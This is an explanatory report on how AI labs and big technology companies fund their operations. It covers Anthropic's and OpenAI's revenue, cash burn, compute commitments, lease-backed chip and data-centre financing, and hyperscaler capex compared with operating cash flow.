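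Anthropic depends less on its largest customers than it did in 2025. Two unnamed companies each supplied 12% of its revenue that year, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article that cites Reuters. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%. The five largest together supplied about 25% over the nine months and 21% in the third quarter. These percentages must count the final buyer as the customer, because three cloud companies handled 48% of sales and at least one of them would otherwise exceed 10%. Anthropic relies much more on those three as sales channels than on any one buyer.

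Some investors guessed that the two large customers of 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which sell coding tools that run on several labs' models. Nobody has confirmed this. The guess fits the widespread view that software development is Anthropic's main market, but the company has not published a breakdown by product. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who calls Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, the biggest driver of its growth. Claude Code passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue in February. Anthropic's total was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and averaged $19 billion over the first quarter, so Claude Code supplied between an eighth and a little over a quarter. That share excludes developers who use Claude through other companies' tools, and it could have changed a lot since.

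Lorica doubts that other professions will spend as freely as developers. When software becomes cheaper to write, companies may write more of it, but an insurer has a limited number of claims to process. Suppose the price of an agent's work on a task falls from $10 to $5. A software team might give the agent twice as many tasks, leaving the lab's revenue unchanged. An insurer with 10,000 claims a month would pay $50,000 instead of $100,000. However, AI is still a very small expense for most large companies. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that these payments make up less than 0.1% of those customers' expenses.

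Anthropic may also have to give up some of its revenue. It estimates that 5% to 7% came from customers who broke its rules, which would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months. Some outside experts told Fried that much of this is distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of queries and trains another model on the answers.

### How quickly business revenue could fall

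A company that pays by the token can cut its spending without cancelling anything. It can cap each team's budget, send easy tasks to a cheaper model, or stop running agents overnight. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had contracted to buy $13.8 billion of services that it had not yet delivered, less than it sold in the third quarter alone. The contracted total was up from $10.8 billion in June, and Kahn reports that Anthropic is offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. Anthropic could not replace lost revenue with advertising, which it has no plan to sell (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

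The evidence that budgets are already tightening is weak. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described businesses balking at the cost of AI in June, but Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half in the following quarter. Some customers may well have capped their spending, but increased spending by others more than made up for it.

There is better evidence that customers switch. Companies often use Anthropic and OpenAI side by side and move work to whichever has the better model for a task. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space." Even customers who stay with Anthropic rarely stay with one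 model. Models it had released in the six months before September supplied more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. A lab that fell behind for two or three quarters could therefore lose a large part of its sales.

Replacing a model completely is harder than trying another one. 程 points out that many companies want several models anyway and that migrating between them has a cost. A company may have written instructions, tests and security rules for Claude, and would have to check them all again if it switched. This probably slows large customers more than it slows developers, who can often change models through a menu.

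Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put downward pressure on prices. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, so it needs less from Anthropic. American hosting companies such as Fireworks also offer the newer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and do not retain customers' data, which removes one reason for avoiding a Chinese model. So far the measurable effect on Anthropic is modest. Even if competition caused all $600 million of price cuts and discounts, the effect was less than 4% of third-quarter revenue. That figure excludes work that customers sent elsewhere from the start.

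### Have businesses replaced consumers as the main source of revenue?

Businesses now supply most of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. If they supplied 74% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and 52% of OpenAI's, they paid about $17.7 billion of a combined $27 billion, or two-thirds. Accounting differences don't change who paid the majority. Even if cloud companies kept four-fifths of what they sold for Anthropic, and consumers supplied the full 26% of its reported revenue, businesses would still have paid about 55% of the two labs' net revenue. On similar assumptions, businesses supplied about half of the combined total in 2025, so their majority is recent.

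Most of the shift came from Anthropic's growth, and OpenAI's business revenue has only just passed its consumer revenue. A fall in consumer subscriptions would therefore still hurt OpenAI badly, while a fall in coding budgets would affect Anthropic much sooner. The comparison excludes Google, which has not disclosed its Gemini revenue. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how much of its business revenue comes from software development.

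## How do AI labs cover what their revenue does not?

When a lab spends more than its customers pay, the difference has to come from its savings, investors or lenders. The effect on its cash over a year is simple arithmetic:

closing cash = opening cash + revenue + new equity + new debt − spending

A lab never has to return equity, the money investors pay for shares, but it must repay debt with interest. A lab's cash burn, or negative free cash flow, is its spending minus its revenue, which is how much its cash would fall in a year without new funding. This is slightly simplified, because customers may pay before or after the lab records a sale.

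### Cash at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). With about $35 billion in revenue, it would spend about $80 billion. A source familiar with the company's finances told Forlini in early December that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet. By then it had probably burned about $41 billion of the $45 billion, so the cash it started the year with and the equity and debt it raised during the year must have totaled roughly $170 billion.

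*OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI is expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, up from $8 billion in 2025. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves an average of nearly $14 billion for each of the other three. In February, OpenAI had forecast $25 billion for the year. 杨 attributes the outflow mainly to compute contracts and hardware development, including a custom chip called Jalapeno and a consumer device.

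The $130 billion figure comes from one unnamed source. Both 杨 and 信報's *OpenAI據報預計今年燒錢速度加快至450億美元* (2026) put OpenAI's cash at more than $100 billion at the end of September. To have $130 billion in December without new funding, it would have needed about $140 billion in September. That is possible, but the newer figure may also include new funding or non-cash assets.

*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, when it forecasts revenue of about $105 billion. If it met that forecast and raised nothing more, it would end 2027 with about $85 billion left. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July projection of $278 billion in burn from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the $85 billion OpenAI expects to burn in the first two years leaves $193 billion for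 the last three. The money left at the end of 2027 would cover part of that, and OpenAI would have to raise the other $110 billion or so. It would need more if this year's overrun adds to the total instead of bringing spending forward.

Anthropic has more cash and is not burning it. It held about $131 billion before its November share sale, and 杨 puts its third-quarter cash flow at positive $2.6 billion. Nolan's higher figure, $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, includes money Anthropic could borrow through an available credit line. AInauten's *Anthropic Finalizing $15 Billion Pre-IPO Credit Facility* describes a $15 billion line, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

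Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*). Dina puts the proceeds at more than $100 billion. Banks that run a share sale usually have an option to buy extra shares, which could explain part of the gap. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that this option could raise the total from SpaceX's June IPO by 15%, from $75 billion to $86.25 billion. The same percentage would bring Anthropic's total to about $93 billion, still short of $100 billion.

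Some of the $81 billion may have gone to existing shareholders, because Anthropic's October prospectus allowed them to sell shares alongside the company. Anthropic therefore had at most about $212 billion after the sale, not counting the extra-share option or any cash it generated in the fourth quarter.

### Why published losses and commitments differ

OpenAI's loss for 2025 was $8 billion, $21 billion or $38.5 billion, depending on the measure. The $8 billion is its cash burn, and the $21 billion is its operating loss, or costs minus revenue. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports the $38.5 billion figure from audited documents. The extra $17.6 billion must come from items outside ordinary operations, such as changes in the value of financial agreements. Cash burn can be much smaller than the operating loss because pay in shares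 uses no cash and some bills are due later.

The gap between operating loss and net loss is even larger at Anthropic, which had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 but a net loss of $80.7 billion, as Rijo reports. Most of that gap comes from an accounting adjustment for convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so does the lender's claim, and the company must record the increase as a loss. No cash leaves the company, and Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted in practice.

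Cash burn is the best measure of how long a lab's money will last, but the operating loss is a better measure of how far its revenue falls short of its costs. Counting pay in shares as a cost, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It had costs of $2.35 for each dollar of revenue, compared with $1.03 at Anthropic.

A compute commitment is a contract that requires a lab to pay for computing capacity in future years. Published totals often mix these contracts with plans that the lab could still change.

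| Lab | Date in 2026 | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February | about $600bn | Compute target to 2030 |
| OpenAI | July | about $856bn | Projected compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |
| OpenAI | September | $750bn | Compute deals to 2030 |
| Anthropic | September | $517bn | Compute deals reported by the press |
| Anthropic | October 26 | at least $475bn | Cloud purchases only |
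| Anthropic | October 26 | up to $750bn | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| Anthropic | November 2 | $895.4bn | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed in October |

The September figures come from Parekh (2026), *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*, and the October figures come from Kahn. OpenAI's projection rose 43% between February and July, but Stan warns that the later figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure. Anthropic's total rose partly because it signed more contracts and partly because the November figure includes more of them. Its commitment to Google's cloud alone grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between its two filings.

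Anthropic may pay more than the $895.4 billion it has disclosed in commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside that total. Including them would bring it above $1 trillion, or about five times Anthropic's cash after the IPO. The payments run over roughly two decades, so Anthropic does not need the money now. But its nearer obligations are still heavy, including five-year leases with Broadcom worth $161 billion, an average of $32 billion a year.

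Not all of these contracts are equally binding. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus. The payments from December 2026 onward total $37.5 billion, but if Anthropic gave notice at the start of that month, it would owe only about $3.75 billion of that.

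Suppliers may also fail to deliver. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that the data-centre company Nscale holds a commitment worth 3,133 times its annual revenue. To build the promised capacity, Nscale will have to raise far more than it earns.

OpenAI's plan similarly relies on partners. OpenAI projected $856 billion in spending on compute and infrastructure but $278 billion in cash burn, so revenue would have to cover the other $578 billion, plus salaries and all other expenses. Stan explains that burn could fall while planned spending rose because partners finance much of the construction.

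### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's $34.5 billion chip deal shows how a lab can use equipment it could not have bought. The five-year lease covers Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, which together draw more than one gigawatt of power. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, alongside Blackstone and several global banks.

The borrower, a special-purpose company called AI XPV Platform, owns the racks of chips and collects Anthropic's lease payments. Because one company holds the chips, lease and debt, lenders know which payments and equipment they can claim.

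Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Because of this staging, the amount they have at risk is never much more than the value of the equipment they could seize. According to a sponsored article in The Information, lenders expect AI chips to lose their value over six years, so a five-year lease covers most of the time the chips are worth anything.

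The debt has three parts, called tranches, with different rights if the money runs short.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom's promise to cover losses is called a backstop. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds of a sale would go to the A1 and A2 investors, and Broadcom would pay whatever they were still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. That limit is why capefearadvisors gives the guarantee as $29 billion while Epoch AI describes $30 billion of supported debt.

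Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the full $34.5 billion was outstanding, and the chips sold for $12 billion. The A1 and A2 investors, who are owed $30 billion, would receive $12 billion from the sale and $18 billion from Broadcom. The B investors would lose all of their $4.5 billion. If the chips sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B investors would recover $2 billion.

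### Data centres with Google's support

Developers at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic's computers. The loans range from $1.3 billion at Abernathy to $5.7 billion at Meridian Arc. A separate company at each site borrows the money, builds the data centre and rents it to Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

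At the Lake Mariner site, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Fluidstack signed a ten-year lease, with options to extend it twice by five years, and starts paying as each building is ready. Google promised that if Fluidstack defaulted, it would either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

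Google's support at Lake Mariner starts only when the lease on a building begins. Until then, lenders rely on TeraWulf's commitment to pay for finishing construction. The chip lenders don't face the risk of unfinished construction, because they pay out as working equipment arrives.

### What the interest rates show

Investors wanted 8.5% for B, the debt without Broadcom's support, and 5.75% for A2, which has it. The gap of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion. Part of the gap reflects A2's earlier repayment, so Epoch AI treats the whole gap as an upper limit on what Broadcom's promise is worth to investors.

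The 8.5% rate shows that some investors would accept the risk of an Anthropic default for enough interest, but they might not have lent all $34.5 billion on those terms, since 87% of the debt had Broadcom's support. The gap can't be used to price Google's support, because Lake Mariner had no comparable loan without that support. Lake Mariner's 7.75% rate is higher than A2's even though a richer company backs the rent, probably because of construction delays and the limits on Google's promise.

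A supplier's support makes borrowing cheaper by moving risk to the supplier, so it depends on how much risk the supplier can carry. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the deal as the first in a series that could finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs by 2028. At the same debt per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed the same share each time, it could owe up to $580 billion in the worst case, before subtracting what labs would have repaid by then. Lenders would probably start to doubt Broadcom's promise long before its potential liability grew that large.

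### When suppliers are also investors

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, and they also sell what labs need. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned*, likewise describes Microsoft as both OpenAI's partner and its landlord. These investors get little formal control over Anthropic. Its prospectus describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

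Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. capefearadvisors reports that it also offers a credit facility, from which Anthropic can borrow more as Amazon delivers more computing capacity. AllMind found $15 billion left on this facility in July. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, in about May 2029. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion. That matches the sum of the notes, the $15 billion, an option to invest $5 billion more, and $5 billion that Amazon put into Anthropic's last private funding round.

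That round raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Hyperscalers provided $15 billion of it, which they had already promised, according to GIC, a Singaporean state fund that co-led the round. Augment reports that the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part. An earlier $30 billion round, at a valuation of $380 billion, included part of the money that Microsoft and Nvidia had promised, according to Anthropic's announcement.

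Critics call such deals circular. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. Other investors may mistake the chipmaker's $10 billion in sales for outside demand and lend or invest more.

Defenders of these deals can reply that the supplier is betting on outside demand. In this example, the chipmaker has in effect swapped chips that cost it $4 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. If the lab never finds enough customers, the shares become worthless and the chipmaker loses the $4 billion. It profits only if outside customers eventually want what the lab sells, or if it sells its shares to someone who still believes they will.

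Anthropic's accounts mostly support the reply. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was well above its compute costs, and it had not yet spent most of the money it had raised from investors. Its future commitments to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business total at least $389.9 billion, so Amazon's $33 billion could pay for only a small part of them. The charge is stronger against OpenAI. Cash burn makes up more than half of its spending this year, so it needs investors' money, including any that comes from suppliers, to pay its bills.

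These ties concentrate risk even where customers cover the bills. Augment cites a Fortune report that about half of Amazon's and Google's recent AI profit gains came from raising the stated value of their Anthropic stakes. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Google could lose a customer and part of those gains at once, and might also have to pay the rent on data centres it supports.

Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, is also a private venture, although President Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025. OpenAI listed the first equity investors as SoftBank, Oracle, the Abu Dhabi-backed investment company MGX and itself. They planned to invest $500 billion over four years, and the announcement included no federal funding. The $500 billion was a target that the partners still had to finance, so it can't be added to OpenAI's cash.

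### Is financing becoming a limit?

In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute, citing the nearly $50 billion lent for Anthropic's buildout. The November IPO raised another $81 billion, which strengthened the case.

In September, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026) reports that by the end of October the company had cut its target to about $20 billion because some investors reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares. OpenAI also lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and has since given investors more time. 财联社's *OpenAI罕见“落魄* (2026) describes this as OpenAI's first fundraising difficulty since it launched ChatGPT, though MGX, SoftBank, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz are expected to take part.

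Investors complained to the Financial Times about OpenAI's opaque accounts and its rate of spending, according to Landymore. They also had an alternative in Anthropic, which was selling shares at about the same time and had far smaller losses. One investor in both companies called OpenAI "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO".

The missing $10 billion is too small to limit OpenAI's computing soon. It equals less than three months of burn at this year's average rate, and OpenAI reportedly has 13 times as much on its balance sheet. The problem is also as much the price of OpenAI's shares as the availability of money. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, $20 billion buys 1.6% of the company. At half that valuation, it would buy 3.1%, which would dilute existing shareholders more but would hardly stop the company from building.

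Debt may be a tougher constraint for OpenAI, which plans to borrow to fund its growth but has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. In The Information's sponsored article, CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said markets would always finance capacity for "investment-grade customer contracts", meaning contracts with customers whom rating agencies consider safe. OpenAI would need a supplier or another partner to reassure lenders. The article's headline calls capital the real bottleneck in AI, but the article quotes executives of cloud companies that need to raise capital themselves, and one of them thought the timing of construction and demand was often the bigger problem.

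The value of chips as loan collateral is also in doubt. The Information reported in early December that some Nvidia servers had gone unsold and rental rates were falling. If that continues, lenders will recover less when a borrower defaults and may demand higher interest rates or larger guarantees. Anthropic was still paying extra for short-term compute in the third quarter, so any glut is recent or confined to certain chips.

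Reports of Anthropic's share price conflict, so they are an unclear guide to investors' mood. Around the start of December, the Financial Times put the company's market value at $1.4 trillion, below its IPO valuation, while Forlini reported on December 4 that its shares were 45% above their IPO price. Both can be right only if the shares rose by more than half within a few days.

Epoch AI's conclusion still holds for Anthropic, and probably for OpenAI until the end of 2027 if revenue grows as planned. It is much less certain for the three years after that, when OpenAI would need to raise about $110 billion, more than five times the amount it is struggling to raise now.

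## How do the big technology companies pay for their data centres?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so another company usually has to buy the servers first. The largest buyers are Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Alphabet and Meta also run and fund their own frontier labs.

### What the four companies spend

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the four companies' capex at just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of the year and expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in total, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter.

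| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | over $140bn (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |

Amazon's and Microsoft's figures include finance leases, which work like buying equipment in instalments. In cash, Amazon spent $75.9 billion (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 2026) and Microsoft spent $39.4 billion (格隆汇, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩*, 2026). That brings the cash total to about $202 billion.

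Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's budget also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, accounted for $51.1 billion of its third-quarter capex, or 65% of the total, though Fitzgerald also gives the share as 73%. At those rates, between $60 billion and $77 billion of this year's $220 billion will go to other parts of Amazon. AWS also runs ordinary websites and databases, so not all of its share is for AI. Alphabet is less diversified. It told investors that the vast majority of its capex went on technical infrastructure to support AI, and that about 65% of that infrastructure spending was for servers and networking equipment and the rest for data centres.

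### Where the cash comes from

Alphabet still earns most of its money from advertising. Its third-quarter revenue was $127.6 billion, including $82.0 billion from advertising and $30.7 billion from cloud computing (凤凰网, 2026, *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%*). Google Services, the segment that contains Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $39.2 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Google Cloud made $11.1 billion (정, 2026, *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락*). Google Services therefore earned 78% of the two segments' combined profit. The rest of Alphabet, which includes central costs and shared AI research, lost about $9.7 billion.

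Gemini subscriptions contribute little by comparison. Google Services took in $14.3 billion from sources other than advertising, which include YouTube subscriptions, app-store fees and phones as well as Gemini. Losing $4 billion of AI subscription revenue in a quarter would cut OpenAI's revenue by 40% and Alphabet's by 3%.

Meta's lab depends even more on advertising, which brought in $63.06 billion of the company's $64.60 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). The lab released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse agents in the first six weeks, but Meta has given no revenue figure for them. Meta told investors that Muse takes a lot of computing to run and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to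 $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company is moving money to AI from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality business, and creating a new class of shares.

Meta can also earn a return on AI without selling it to anyone. Its advertising prices rose 14% in a year and the number of ads it showed rose 10%, which the company credits partly to better AI recommendations. Advertisers that used its AI assistant's suggestions increased their spending by 9% compared with similar businesses. Meta has not disclosed how much of its growth comes from AI, and the advertisers that followed the suggestions may have been planning to spend more anyway.

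Amazon and Microsoft rely less on consumers. AWS made $17.8 billion of Amazon's $28.1 billion operating profit in the third quarter, according to Amazon (2026). The retail segments made the other $10.3 billion, but their revenue includes $19.6 billion from advertising (Xinhua, *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines*, 2026). Without advertising, retail would probably have lost money. Microsoft made an operating profit of $45.9 billion on revenue of $92.3 billion. Its Azure cloud service supplied $33.2 billion of that revenue, and established products such as Office supplied much of the rest.

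Google DeepMind and Meta's lab therefore depend on consumers too but, unlike OpenAI, mostly through advertising. Consumers don't have to pay for Gemini or Muse as long as they keep searching, scrolling and buying what they see advertised. A recession that cut advertising budgets could hurt both labs even if AI subscriptions held up.

Google also risks losing search revenue if consumers turn to AI instead. Search revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and investors worry that AI answers are replacing searches. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after the results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. If people went back to searching instead of using chatbots, OpenAI would lose revenue and Google might gain some.

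### Has spending overtaken cash flow?

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it pays for investment. Epoch AI compared it with cash capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, using their filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow had grown about 23% a year and capex about 70%. If both trends continued, the time until capex caught up would be:

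years to crossing = ln(operating cash flow ÷ capex) ÷ ln(1.70 ÷ 1.23)

For example, if a company's capex is 85% of its operating cash flow, capex would overtake cash flow in half a year. Epoch AI projected that the five companies' combined capex would overtake their combined operating cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. The projected date ranged from the second to the fourth quarter depending on where the cash-flow trend started, and seasonal adjustment delayed it by about a quarter.

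| Company | Projected crossing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | Capex was 174% of operating cash flow in fiscal 2026 |
| Amazon | About mid-2026 | Free cash flow of –$42.4bn over the 12 months to September |
| Alphabet | Q1 2027 | –$9.1bn in Q3 2026, its second negative quarter in a row |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | –$2.1bn in Q3 2026 |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | Still positive |

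The filings support the projection that the group's capex would exceed its operating cash flow, and Alphabet and Meta reached that point earlier than their own trends implied. Amazon's operating cash flow averaged $42 billion a quarter over the past year, so its third-quarter capex probably exceeded it by about $34 billion. Adding Alphabet's and Meta's shortfalls brings the total to $45 billion. Microsoft would have needed about $84 billion of operating cash flow to offset that and cover its own capex, which is implausible because it is more than 90% of its revenue that quarter. Including Oracle would widen the gap.

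One quarter can exaggerate the problem, however. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and added $3.2 billion to its inventory as it prepared to sell its own AI chips to other companies. Without those two items, its shortfall would have been less than $1 billion. Meta subtracts finance lease repayments from its free cash flow and Epoch AI does not, so Meta may not have had a shortfall on Epoch AI's measure. Over twelve months, the four largest companies together still had $62.4 billion of free cash flow, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Amazon usually collects a lot of cash over the holidays, which could briefly push the group's quarterly free cash flow back above zero.

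A 2025 US tax law also increases the companies' cash flows by letting them write off investment faster, as Alphabet (2025) noted in its results.

The gap will probably widen in 2027. The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026) cites a forecast in a July Reuters analysis that the five companies' annual capex would rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, and their operating cash flow by $340 billion. That is $1.57 of extra capex for each extra dollar of operating cash flow. Amazon has since said it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four largest companies will likely spend a total of $1 trillion that year.

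### Bonds, share sales and leases

Until recently these companies paid for almost all of their capex from their own cash. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, found that the five companies' debt grew by an amount equal to 9% of their capex in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. Their debt totalled about $700 billion, and each company except Oracle owed no more than about one year's profit before interest, tax and depreciation. They could borrow much more before rating agencies became concerned, although demand for their bonds may be weakening. Amazon's $25 billion bond sale this summer attracted orders for 2.5 times the amount on offer, compared with 3.2 times in March.

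In the third quarter Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares, raising more than four times what it needed to cover its negative free cash flow, and bought back none of its own shares. It will need some of that money soon, because its guidance implies capex of $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. In June it had announced a share sale of $84.75 billion, the largest ever by a listed company. Of that, $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI investment. The other $40 billion was mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, which leaves Alphabet with more cash for other uses.

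Leases let a company add capacity without paying for construction. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It has committed about $8.2 billion, and its partners will supply the other $32.8 billion. Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Most of the construction cost therefore never appears in Meta's capex. FactSet estimates that the five companies had about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that were not yet on their balance sheets.

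*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has contracts to buy $924.4 billion of chips, servers, electricity and other items, such as video rights. That is more than four years of capex at the 2026 rate. Alphabet has also signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not started, and has guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations, including backstops like those for Anthropic's data centres. It could cancel a planned data centre more easily than it could get out of these contracts.

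Oracle is the weakest of the five financially. In July, S&P cut its credit rating to one notch above junk, citing its growing capital spending, negative free cash flow and reliance on a few customers. Oracle is building capacity for OpenAI and has signed leases of 15 to 19 years that start in its 2027 to 2029 fiscal years. OpenAI's known compute deals run only to 2030. If OpenAI did not renew, Oracle would still owe rent into the 2040s.

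### How the cost reaches profits

Companies spread the cost of servers over their expected life through a yearly charge called depreciation. If a company buys $12 billion of servers and expects them to last six years, it spends $12 billion of cash in the first year but deducts only $2 billion from that year's profit. It deducts another $2 billion in each of the next five years, whether or not it buys anything else.

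Amazon could report its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, in the same quarter that its twelve-month free cash flow reached –$42.4 billion, because capital spending reduces profit only gradually, through depreciation. At Alphabet, third-quarter depreciation rose 49% in a year to $8.4 billion, while capex rose 114% to $51.4 billion. Alphabet generally spreads the cost of servers and networking equipment over six years. If it kept spending at the third-quarter rate and put 65% into such equipment, depreciation on that equipment alone would reach about $33 billion a quarter after six years. That is about four times its total depreciation today and more than 80% of its current operating profit. Alphabet would need much more revenue just to keep its profits level.

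The charge would rise sooner if chips wore out or became obsolete faster than the companies assume. The $12 billion of servers would cost $4 billion a year if the expense were spread over three years instead of six. The investor Michael Burry has argued that the companies assume chips will last too long. FactSet found in July that rents and second-hand prices for Nvidia chips released three to six years earlier were holding up, which supported the longer lifetimes. It attributed this partly to a shortage of compute, but the reports in early December of unsold servers and falling rents suggest that the shortage may be easing.

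FactSet estimates that servers and processors make up about 60% of capital spending on data centres in 2026, up from 43% in 2022. Microsoft put about 75% of its third-quarter capital spending into short-lived assets. A building can last for decades, but a company has to replace its servers every few years to keep the same computing capacity, so more of today's spending will recur.

Gains on AI investments can also make profits look better than the underlying business. Alphabet gained $99.0 billion in the second quarter from stakes in companies such as SpaceX and Anthropic, then lost $8.7 billion in the third. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of second-quarter gains, mainly from Anthropic. Neither company can buy servers with these gains unless it sells the shares or borrows against them.

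### How much cloud business comes from OpenAI and Anthropic?

AWS, Azure and Google Cloud had combined revenue of $110 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute that quarter, and OpenAI's budget of about $50 billion for the year averages $12.5 billion a quarter. If all of this had gone to the three cloud businesses, it would have made up about a fifth of their revenue. The true share is probably lower, because the labs also pay Oracle, SpaceX and smaller cloud companies.

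Microsoft may be more dependent than average. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter. That would be 11% of Microsoft's revenue and, if it all went to Azure, 30% of Azure's. The figure needs confirmation because the site uses AI to help produce its articles. It also seems high, since it would be about four-fifths of OpenAI's average quarterly compute budget, and OpenAI has signed deals with many other suppliers.

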